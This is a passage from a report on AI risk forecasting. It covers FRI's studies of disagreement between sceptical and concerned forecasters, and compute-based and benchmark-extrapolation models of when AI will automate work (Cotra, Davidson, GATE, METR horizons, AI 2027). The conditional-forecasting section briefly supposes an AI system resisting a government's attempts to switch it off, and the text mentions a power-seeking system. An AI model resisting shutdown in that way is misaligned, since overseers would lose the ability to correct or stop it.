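The question about testers would do most to reduce disagreement between the groups. It asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will reach that conclusion by the end of 2030. This was the best question for reducing disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

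Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a middling pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the testers find these abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so the gap grows to 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael drops to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points. Yael gave a positive finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, which the researchers combine into 22% using the geometric mean of odds. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, a reduction of one point or 4.6%. (The published figures are 1.2 points and 5.35%, because the researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and applied the percentage to the gap.)

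Even this small reduction depends on using the combined 22% as the chance of a positive finding. At Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because nobody with consistent beliefs can expect evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction. The gap narrows on average only if Yael is overestimating the chance of a positive finding. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from concerned people lowering their estimates when nothing bad turns up.

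The answers to some questions would probably push the groups further apart. A concerned participant, Riley, put the risk at 30%, and would move to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates and to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic paired with Riley wouldn't move in either case, and gave only a 1% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates. With the same method of combining probabilities, the expected gap between the two grows from 30 to about 33 percentage points.

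### The rest of the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that events by 2030 explain little of the disagreement. They also doubt that misunderstanding caused it, because the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

Much of the disagreement is about when things will happen and how bad they will be. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. For a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population or very low human well-being, the median estimates over the next thousand years were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the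 sceptics. Before 2100 they were 35% and 7.6%, a ratio of less than five, compared with over 160 for existential catastrophe at the end of the project.

Sceptics tended to list everything that would have to happen for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. The same two framings made Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates so different. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments without real examples. In the comments on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, one reader suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because there is no precedent to cite. Another replied that this was probably the explanation, but still took the sceptics' refusal to change their estimates as strong evidence that the arguments for high risk are weak.

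### Conditional trees

In the other FRI study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches at each such event and gives a revised risk at the end of every branch. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then made more careful forecasts on a shortlist, while 11 concerned experts answered random parts of the shortlist.

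For questions resolving by 2030, the superforecasters gained nine times as much information on average from the interview questions as from popular AI questions on forecasting websites, though the popular questions were not meant to predict extinction.

The rankings within the shortlist are much less reliable. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, elections or the internet. It averaged 3.6% of the maximum information among superforecasters, but most of that came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of this person's total risk therefore came from cases where the event happened (0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005), and the question scored 25% of the maximum for them. The other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5%. After correcting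 for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant differences between questions in either group.

The same finding could also move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions. The most informative question for the experts was whether there would still be no aligned AGI in 2070. A yes raised their estimates by half on average but lowered the superforecasters' estimates by about a fifth, possibly because the superforecasters took it to mean that nobody had built AGI at all.

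The adversarial collaboration asked about one event at a time, so it couldn't detect interactions between events. For the tree, seven superforecasters estimated the risk under all 16 combinations of four events: large numbers of people being shut out, cheap pathogens capable of causing extinction, a million unintended deaths from AI followed by a weak response, and developers shutting down a power-seeking system. Their average estimate was 0.94%. It fell to about 0.3% if none of the events happened and rose to about 10% if all did. So even these sceptics could imagine evidence that would bring them close to the concerned group's estimates, although they thought such evidence very unlikely.

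FRI put the main question and four of the indicators on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, in *Conditional Trees* (2024). It has since surveyed technical and non-technical experts about AI progress, asking them to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. That question measures what experts expect, but not how their estimates of catastrophe would change if they were wrong. It also has no option for experts who think none of the scenarios fits.

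### Stated updates and real ones

Conditional forecasts are useful only if people would change their minds as they predict, and there are already signs that they wouldn't. One question in the adversarial collaboration was about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, concerned participants' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe, if both happened, was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, below the group's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet several lowered them that same spring because policymakers were paying attention. As Yudkowsky argued about multi-stage estimates, people find it hard to imagine in advance how they would react to a surprise.

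The conditions are ambiguous. If the US passes strict AI laws by 2030, the laws may reduce the risk, but their passage may also mean that something frightening has happened. Most participants seem to have considered both, so their answers don't show whether they think the laws would help. People may also picture different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system resisting a government's attempts to switch it off, while a sceptic may imagine something harmless that only technically meets the condition. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* notes that people who disagree often break a question down differently. A shared list of conditions can therefore miss the ones that matter most to some of them.

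Both samples were also small, and the researchers chose the participants for their views. The gap in the adversarial collaboration reflects this selection, so it is a poor measure of how far AI researchers in general disagree. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly resampled their participants, the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top, but much of the sceptics' ranking proved to be noise. The conditional trees study isn't an independent check, because its eight superforecasters had all taken part in the adversarial collaboration.

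### A crux that has come true

Most of the 2030 questions are still open, but the one about mathematics appears to have resolved. It asked whether by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The proof was found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Under the rules, a panel at Open Philanthropy decides whether an AI system supplied the key pieces, and the panel doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

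The participants' 2023 answers imply that the proof should barely change their estimates. The median sceptic would be at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant would be at 20%, slightly lower than if AI had failed. But these were ten-minute forecasts about a single event, and AI has solved many other hard problems in the same year. Someone who would barely change their estimate after one proof might change it more after many such results.

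The result doesn't clearly favour either side's judgement about AI progress. The sceptics gave this event a 20% chance and the concerned group gave it 10%. But in an earlier FRI tournament in 2022, superforecasters expected AI to first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

Published estimates from after the 2023 study are scarce. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters in the conditional trees study raised their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether events or thinking through the 16 combinations had changed the forecasters' minds. FRI doesn't appear to have published new estimates from the 22 participants since the Riemann proof. Asking them again would be an easy way to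 test whether their estimates changed as they had predicted.

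## Models that forecast AI from computing power

Some forecasters calculate when AI will reach a given level instead of judging the date directly. They estimate how much computing power it would take to train such a system and project when somebody will be able to afford it. Anyone can change these models' inputs, and the oldest model is now six years old, so some of the inputs can be checked against events.

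### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model that forecasts AI from computing power. She estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The unit of computing power is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Google's PaLM, a large language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

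The first half of the model estimates how many FLOP it would take to train TAI with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody can measure this, so Cotra uses the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asks how much computing went into producing one. The question has several defensible answers, which she calls anchors:

- The lifetime anchor counts what a brain computes between birth and the age of 32.
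- The evolution anchor counts what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons.
- The three neural network anchors imagine an artificial network that does as much computing as the brain for each second of experience, and estimate how much experience it would need in training.
- The genome anchor is similar, but gives the network only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

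The neural network anchors differ in their effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. A system that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one that runs a company might not get it for months. Cotra considers horizons from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years) and groups them into short, medium and long.

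Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarized the model in 2022 with the weights and medians below. The last column roughly converts the medians into dates, using a later comparison in which Cotra's trends reach 10³³ FLOP in 2043, 10³⁶ in 2050 and 10³⁹ in 2062. The dates for the other anchors come from extending the same slopes.

| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP needed | Approximate year |
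|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2030 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10³² | 2041 |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 2043 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2047 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ | 2054 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2070 |
| More than any of these | 10% | | |

The second half of the model projects how much computing developers will be able to afford. Cotra assumes that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country, and then grows only as fast as the economy.

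Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given task every 2.5 years, these trends multiply the effective compute of the largest training run by about 2.5 each year.

For each year, the model gives the probability that the affordable amount of computing power exceeds the required amount. The probability is 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounds to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

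### What moves Cotra's date

A tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by 2.3 years between 10³³ and 10³⁶ FLOP, and by about four years above that, where spending has reached its cap. The error must therefore be at least 100,000-fold to move the date by two decades. An error that large is plausible because the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are that far apart. Cotra named horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty.

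The lifetime and evolution anchors mostly affect the chance of very early or very late arrival, and matter less for the median. Together they have only 15% of the weight but account for about 70% of the variance between the anchors' medians on a logarithmic scale. Dropping both barely changes the average computing requirement, because the lifetime anchor is far below the others and the evolution anchor is far above them.

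Changing a trend moves the date for every anchor at once. A simple calculation shows by how much. PaLM fell short of 10³⁶ FLOP by a factor of about 4 × 10¹¹. At 2.5 times a year, closing that gap from 2022 takes until about 2052. If algorithms halved the requirement every year instead of every 2.5 years, it would take until about 2042. (This ignores the cap on spending, so both dates are a little early.)

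Cotra also ran the whole model with conservative and aggressive inputs. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the probability of TAI by 2036 is 2% in the conservative run, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive run. The median arrival date is 2090 in the conservative run and must be soon after 2036 in the aggressive one, so defensible inputs can shift the median by about half a century.

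Epoch AI's summary treats the affordability half as relatively easy because it extrapolates visible trends. The summary warns that the trends might not last, but its example is an earlier projection that overestimated compute growth.

### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Cotra's trends do not depend on what AI can do, but in Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, AI speeds up the research that improves it. His Full Takeoff Model also estimates how long the transition will last. He measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. This starts earlier than what most people call takeoff, because AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work is still well short of human level overall.

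Davidson's model, like Cotra's, starts with an estimate of the compute needed to train advanced AI. His best guess is that full automation would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He then estimates the ratio between that figure and the compute needed for AI that can do 20% of tasks, which he calls the effective FLOP gap. His best guess for the gap is 10,000, which puts 20% automation at 10³² FLOP, but he thinks anything from 10 to 100 million is plausible.

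There is little evidence for the size of the gap. Extrapolating from the weak link between human brain size and IQ suggests a factor of about 100. GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 with about 300 times as much training compute. If two more improvements of that size would cover the gap, the factor would be about 100,000.

At each time step, the model then multiplies software quality, FLOP per dollar, and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run. That determines the share of tasks AI can do. The share affects the economy and research on software and chips, which set the three quantities for the next step.

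Research improves software and hardware quality according to a version of the research equation described at the start of this report. In Davidson's fit, each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles software quality 1.25 times and FLOP per dollar about five times. He also assumes that investment speeds up once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, a moment he calls "wake-up".

The feedback from automation works as follows. Suppose AI takes over half of all research tasks. People can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles output. AI systems can also do far more of their half than people ever did, but how much this helps depends on how badly the remaining human tasks hold everything up. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, Davidson's best guess is that output rises by a factor between

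1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³

For half the tasks that is between 2 and 8, and for three quarters between 4 and 64. The exponent of 3 comes from a guess about bottlenecks based on evidence he describes as only weakly relevant.

If AI gives no help, a simple calculation divides the gap of four factors of ten by about half a factor of ten a year, giving a takeoff of eight years. Modelling human investment more carefully raises this to 12 years. Adding the feedback from AI's help cuts it to five.

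### Ten thousand runs and a ranking

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the companion website, which Epoch built after coding the model and running Davidson's simulations. Visitors can change the inputs and read four analyses, including a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 samples, another with more aggressive compute requirements, and an analysis of parameter importance that Epoch calls "superficial".

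In the Monte Carlo analysis, half of the draws for each input fall between Davidson's conservative value and his best guess, and half between his best guess and his aggressive value. He also correlates some inputs so that, for instance, draws with fast growth in spending on software research tend to have fast growth in spending on chips. A second run lowers the median requirement for full automation from about 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³¹.

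| | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation possible, 10th percentile | 2030 | 2027 |
| Full automation possible, median | 2043 | 2034 |
| Full automation possible, 90th percentile | 2100 or later | 2055 |
| Takeoff, 10th percentile | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Takeoff, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff, 90th percentile | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

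The typical takeoff in the first run is shorter than the five years that Davidson's best guesses produce, partly because he rejected impossible combinations of inputs. For example, if full automation needed 10³¹ FLOP and the gap were a factor of 10⁸, AI trained with 10²³ FLOP could already do a fifth of all cognitive work, but PaLM was trained with more than that and could not. Redrawing the other inputs in such cases shrinks the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. He also allows for research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortens the typical takeoff further.

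To rank the inputs, he moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value with the others fixed. The most important for takeoff speed, in order, were:

1. the compute needed for full automation;
2. the gap between 20% and 100% automation;
3. the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel;
4. the returns to software research;
5. how much easier research is to automate than other work;
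6. how much the tasks AI can't yet do hold research back;
7. how far AI can make up for less training by thinking longer.

This type of analysis can fairly be called "superficial." It varies one input at a time, so it can't show the strong interaction between the top two inputs, where a low compute requirement rules out a large gap. The compute requirement also ranks first partly because Davidson's range for it is very wide.

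The inputs that matter for the date are slightly different, though the compute requirement again has the largest effect. Lowering its median by five factors of ten brings the median date forward by about nine years, or roughly two years per factor of ten. The effect is smaller than in Cotra's model because AI's own contribution speeds up progress near the end. Davidson estimates that, compared with Cotra's model, the help AI gives before full automation brings the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in training budgets by about two. Letting AI think longer in place of some training brings it forward by about five years, and software progress faster than his cautious assumption would do so by two to five.

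A wider gap between the computing power needed for 20% and 100% automation slows takeoff but brings full automation sooner. If full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP, a gap of a factor of 10⁸ means that AI can do a fifth of cognitive work at 10²⁸ FLOP and then has a long time to help with research. With a gap of a factor of ten, AI is of little use until the end, so takeoff is fast but full automation comes later. A value that is "aggressive" about takeoff speed therefore delays full automation, and an analyst who reports a single ranking of inputs has to state which output it concerns.

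Davidson adjusted the distribution from his model's 10,000 samples by eye, because the model assumes that AI improves smoothly, that people deploy it without delay and that data is never the constraint. His median takeoff stayed at about three years, but his 10th percentile fell from 0.8 years to 0.3 and his 90th rose from 12.5 to 20. He could not have estimated this extra uncertainty from the samples, because they all relied on the same assumptions.

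### GATE

Epoch AI's model *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) also links effective compute to automation and automation to growth. Its main innovation is to calculate investment, whereas Davidson guesses how fast spending will rise after wake-up. Each year, an imaginary planner chooses how much to spend on chips, research and everything else to maximise the long-run value of everyone's consumption. Uncertainty about spending therefore comes from the inputs that shape the planner's choice, such as the returns to research and the cost of expanding chip production quickly.

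GATE's default planner knows exactly how much compute automation will require, unlike real investors. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about this requirement and lets it learn along the way, which Epoch expects to reduce investment and slow automation. A second setting makes the planner ignore some of the benefits that research brings to others, which also lowers investment. Both settings test the model's structure as well as its parameter values. Automation probably arrives earlier in the default run than it would with cautious private investors, but GATE also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, an omission that on its own would make the modeled economy grow too slowly.

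GATE lets users test extreme assumptions about some other structural uncertainties. The model can assume that workers who lose a task to AI either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force permanently. Users can also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land, to see how much it limits growth once AI does most of the work, and change how easily AI's output substitutes for human work. The range of results across these settings is more informative than the central run because the economic evidence doesn't settle which extreme is closer to reality.

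With its median settings, GATE reaches AGI in 2034. This result doesn't independently support Davidson's faster scenarios, because both models draw on Cotra's work to link training compute to the share of tasks AI can do. An error in the compute requirement would affect all three models.

### The forecasts against the record

None of the central dates has arrived, so none has been proved wrong. Cotra's 2050 date also refers to an economic transformation as large as the Industrial Revolution, which could come well after AI matches humans at most work. The growth rates used to calculate the dates are easier to check.

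Cotra and Davidson did well on the general direction but underestimated the pace. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra's report with correctly predicting the current boom and that more computing power would keep producing more capable AI. Davidson's website started with effective compute growing about 2.5 times a year, the same as in Cotra's trends. By early 2025, Epoch AI estimated the actual rate at about 12 times a year, with physical compute growing four- to fivefold and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient. One year of actual growth therefore equalled almost three years of growth in the model. The simple calculation from PaLM to 10³⁶ FLOP gives 2052 at the old rate and about 2033 at the new one.

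In February 2025 a forecaster reran the Full Takeoff Model with the new growth rates and lowered the compute requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³².

| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None (the website's best guess) | 2040 |
| Growth of compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The two changes bring the date forward by about five and eight years when made separately, but by only about 11 years when made together, because a closer target leaves fewer years in which faster growth can help.

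The original sensitivity analyses gave clearer warning of some of these changes than of others. They gave good warning about the compute requirement, which came first in Davidson's ranking. His aggressive run had already shown that a much lower requirement would move the median date to 2034.

Davidson's sensitivity analysis identified software progress as an important input but tested too narrow a range of values for it. He ranked the returns to software research fourth among the inputs that affect takeoff speed. He wrote that most measurements showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, and that he had chosen 2.5 years to be conservative. But a threefold gain each year means a doubling in under eight months, which is faster than the measurements he cited, so his estimate of two to five years' difference was probably too small.

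Growth in training spending was not among the seven leading inputs. One reason is that the ranking was for takeoff speed, while this error mostly affects the date. Another is that Davidson expected the investment surge ("wake-up") to begin only once AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. The rerun estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which is probably easier to automate than most work. If that estimate is right, companies started spending heavily before AI reached the 6% threshold. Raising the growth rates that apply after wake-up would not have corrected this, because wake-up came too late in the model.

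The new dates are also uncertain. The growth rates are measured, though only roughly for algorithms, but the revised compute requirement is calculated from the 2.5% estimate, which its author thought could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. That guess affects the date more than the measured growth rates do. Physical compute also can't keep growing four- to fivefold a year much beyond 2030, because the largest AI companies would each need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for a single generation of models. The rerun's central scenarios allow for a slowdown, and the average date across its scenarios is 2030. Its aggressive scenario put full automation in 2026. With less than a month of 2026 left, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies but is nowhere near doing all economically valuable work.

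In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that updating these models with recent trends gives dates around 2030 instead of 2040. They describe the models as extremely sensitive to their inputs, and write that modest changes in estimates of biological efficiency can move Cotra's date by decades. They also find that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either model independently.

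The claim that modest changes move Cotra's date by decades is too strong. Each tenfold change in her model's compute requirement moves the date by two to four years, so moving it by decades takes a change of a hundred-thousandfold or more. The model responds mildly to the requirement, but nobody knows the requirement to within a hundred-thousandfold. Improving the forecast therefore takes better evidence about the requirement, not different equations. Current AI systems may supply some of that evidence, because researchers can compare what they do with the compute that went into them.

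The review also surveys the literature without testing the models. Language models drafted most of its text, which the researchers then checked, and it describes Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level to far superhuman AI, which is not what his headline numbers measure. But its complaint about the lack of independent testing is fair. The 2025 rerun changed the inputs to Davidson's model and kept its structure, and most public criticism of Cotra's model has done something similar. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions with no stake in the forecasts challenge the core assumptions, publish their sensitivity analyses and keep comparing predictions with outcomes. For the Full Takeoff Model, they could start with the share of work that AI can readily automate, since the model's takeoff speed and revised date both depend on that figure and nobody has measured it well.

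## Models that extrapolate coding benchmarks

Models based on computing power depend on how much of it AI would need, which nobody has measured. Other forecasters extrapolate a coding benchmark score that has risen steadily to estimate when it will reach the level at which AI could replace programmers. They still have to guess what that level is and how the trend will continue beyond the data.

### The time-horizon trend

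These models usually extrapolate the time horizon measured by METR. METR has skilled people do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve of the system's success rate against task length. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The 80% horizon is several times shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

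METR reported in 2025 that the 50% horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For 2024 and 2025 alone, the doubling time was about 3.5 months, though that estimate is based on only a few systems. Going from a one-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one.

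The trend may also slow. Computing power grew exponentially over the same period and probably drove much of the improvement, so horizons would grow more slowly if companies ran short of chips or money. In one projection based on OpenAI's own compute plans, the 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than it does in a straight extrapolation.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then AI research within about two years. It came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of Carlsmith's reviewers. A supplement by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of a leading company's programmers if each were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies.

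The simpler of their two methods extended METR's trend. It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, and Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. They gave about 40% probability to an exponential curve, where every doubling takes the same time, and about 40% to a "superexponential" one, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

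On the superexponential curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, this approaches but never exceeds 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach the two forecasters' thresholds, without accounting for AI speeding up research.

| Curve | Starting horizon | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon |
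|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 15 minutes | 45 | 73 |
| Superexponential | 15 minutes | 29 | 37 |
| Exponential | 15 nanoseconds | 206 | 234 |
| Superexponential | 15 nanoseconds | 45 | 45 |

The choice of threshold moves the date by more than two years with the exponential curve but by eight months with the superexponential one. With the superexponential curve, starting from a horizon 60 billion times shorter adds only 8 to 15 months. So the model's apparent robustness to the starting value and the threshold comes from assuming superexponential growth.

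### titotal's critique and the reply

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model in June 2025. The example with nanoseconds comes from a Reddit user, cited by titotal, who ran the full simulation with that starting value. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs without shrinking doubling times took much longer to produce one.

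The simulation drew many inputs at random but fixed two, the current horizon and the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time. titotal found it remarkable that the second had no range, because it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. Fixing an input leaves its uncertainty out of a Monte Carlo simulation's results, so the published spread of dates was too narrow. With the same initial doubling time, a 15% reduction per doubling would make the horizon infinite after 30 months instead of 45.

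titotal then tested the curve's shape. METR's data contained only 11 systems, and titotal fitted two different superexponential curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted almost equally well. Extended to 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With six curves, each defensible if one accepts some argument for ignoring certain data points, the date for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to about ten years away to never.

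The case for the superexponential curve therefore rests on argument. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. A related argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, although they noted that METR's definition might not allow this, since it measures absolute success rather than success relative to humans. titotal replied that language models learn from examples, and examples of year-long projects are much scarcer than examples of hour-long ones. The curve also behaves oddly near its end, where the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, too short a time for new chips, data or staff to explain the gain.

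The second method, which Lifland and Jurkovic preferred, estimated when AI would reach top human scores on a set of research-engineering tasks, then added time for several gaps between benchmarks and real work. titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had set themselves instead of the curve fitted to those scores. Lifland said the fit had informed the dates. The gap estimates were also direct guesses, with central values adding up to about two years. Removing the assumption that AI would speed up research along the way delayed Lifland's median by four years, so this assumption was one of the most important in the model.

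That assumption also conflicted with the forecasters' own view of the recent past. Running the equation backwards implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by far more than the 3% to 30% that Jurkovic estimated.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They conceded that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from the model, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. AI Futures Project's fuller reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, reports that fixing the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median forecast with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. It also argues that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

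A delay of 27 months is large for a forecast that originally looked about 28 months ahead. titotal was right that the model couldn't establish the 2027 date, because the data gave people who doubted the superexponential curve no reason to accept it. But the same weakness affects confident predictions of a late date, because with 11 data points and several plausible curves, the trend by itself ruled out few dates.

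### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts a slightly different milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

In the new model, time horizons depend on effective compute instead of the calendar. This lets the trend slow down if compute grows more slowly and speed up if AI helps with research. The calculation runs as follows:

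1. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model converts it into a level of effective compute.
2. As effective compute rises towards that level, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.
3. Human and AI coding work combines with the computing power available for experiments to determine how much experimentation a company can do.
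4. The model multiplies this by research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.
5. The result goes into the Jones research equation as research effort. It raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

The model has 33 inputs, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa. The project acknowledges that data supports only some of these values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Three inputs largely determine the date of the Automated Coder: the current doubling time of the time horizon, the horizon the milestone requires, and the "doubling difficulty growth factor". Each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before if this factor is below 1, the same amount if it is 1, and more if it is above 1.

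According to Kwa, the growth factor alone can move the date from 2028 to 2049. Setting it to 1 does not always cause such a long delay. Kokotajlo tried this with his own inputs and got 2034, five years later than with his preferred value, while a reader who set it to 1 on the model's website got 2042. The other inputs probably explain the difference, especially the required horizon, which Kokotajlo sets much lower than Lifland does. The model also assumes that growth in computing power slows around 2030, so a forecast that just misses the years of rapid growth ends up much later.

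The doubling time interacts with the shape in the same way. When Kokotajlo combined the pure exponential with a doubling time of about four months, the date moved earlier, to 2030. Changing only the shape shifts the date by five years, but with the faster doubling time the same change shifts it by about one.

Kokotajlo prefers the superexponential curve on theoretical grounds. He notes the recent acceleration in METR's data but leans against reading it as evidence for the curve, because other benchmarks sped up too and because companies had just begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which they couldn't keep expanding at the same pace. He also lists flaws in the measurements. More skilled people tended to set the times for METR's longer tasks, and because of how METR fits its curve, a system that improves at some tasks can end up with a shorter horizon. He doubts that these flaws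 matter much and still calls the trend the best single source of evidence.

The model's outputs also differ from the forecasters' final views. Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. His 80% range ran from 2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030.

### Where the five extra years came from

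With Lifland's median inputs, the old time-horizon method predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve. The new model predicts the same milestone in December 2031. The project divides the five-year difference as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New input estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Weaker effect of early automation on research | 2 years |
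| Slower projected growth of computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments included as a limit on research | 1 year |

At least three of the five years come from changes to the equations. Measurements of AI systems account for only about 0.6 years, which came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than Lifland expected. Varying only the old model's inputs would have missed most of the correction.

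The largest item combines two changes. The old model in effect set β to 0 in the Jones equation, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. The modellers hadn't noticed they were assuming this. With β above 0, permanently doubling research effort speeds up growth only for a while, and leaves software more efficient by a fixed factor. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, that factor is 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

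The second change concerns AI systems that are good at coding but not yet superhuman. In the old model, these systems already sped up research a great deal, partly because of a programming error in how the model filled in values between the present and the superhuman coder. In the new model, most of the speedup comes only once nearly all coding is automated.

The rate at which AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows controls what happens after the Automated Coder, according to the project's sensitivity analysis. Lifland has said that changing only this input in Kokotajlo's version, from 3.0 to Lifland's own value of 2.1, lengthens the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. The input matters because it helps determine whether AI progress can keep accelerating by itself. As with Davidson's model, the ranking of inputs by their effect on the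 date does not carry over to takeoff.

### A model with eight inputs

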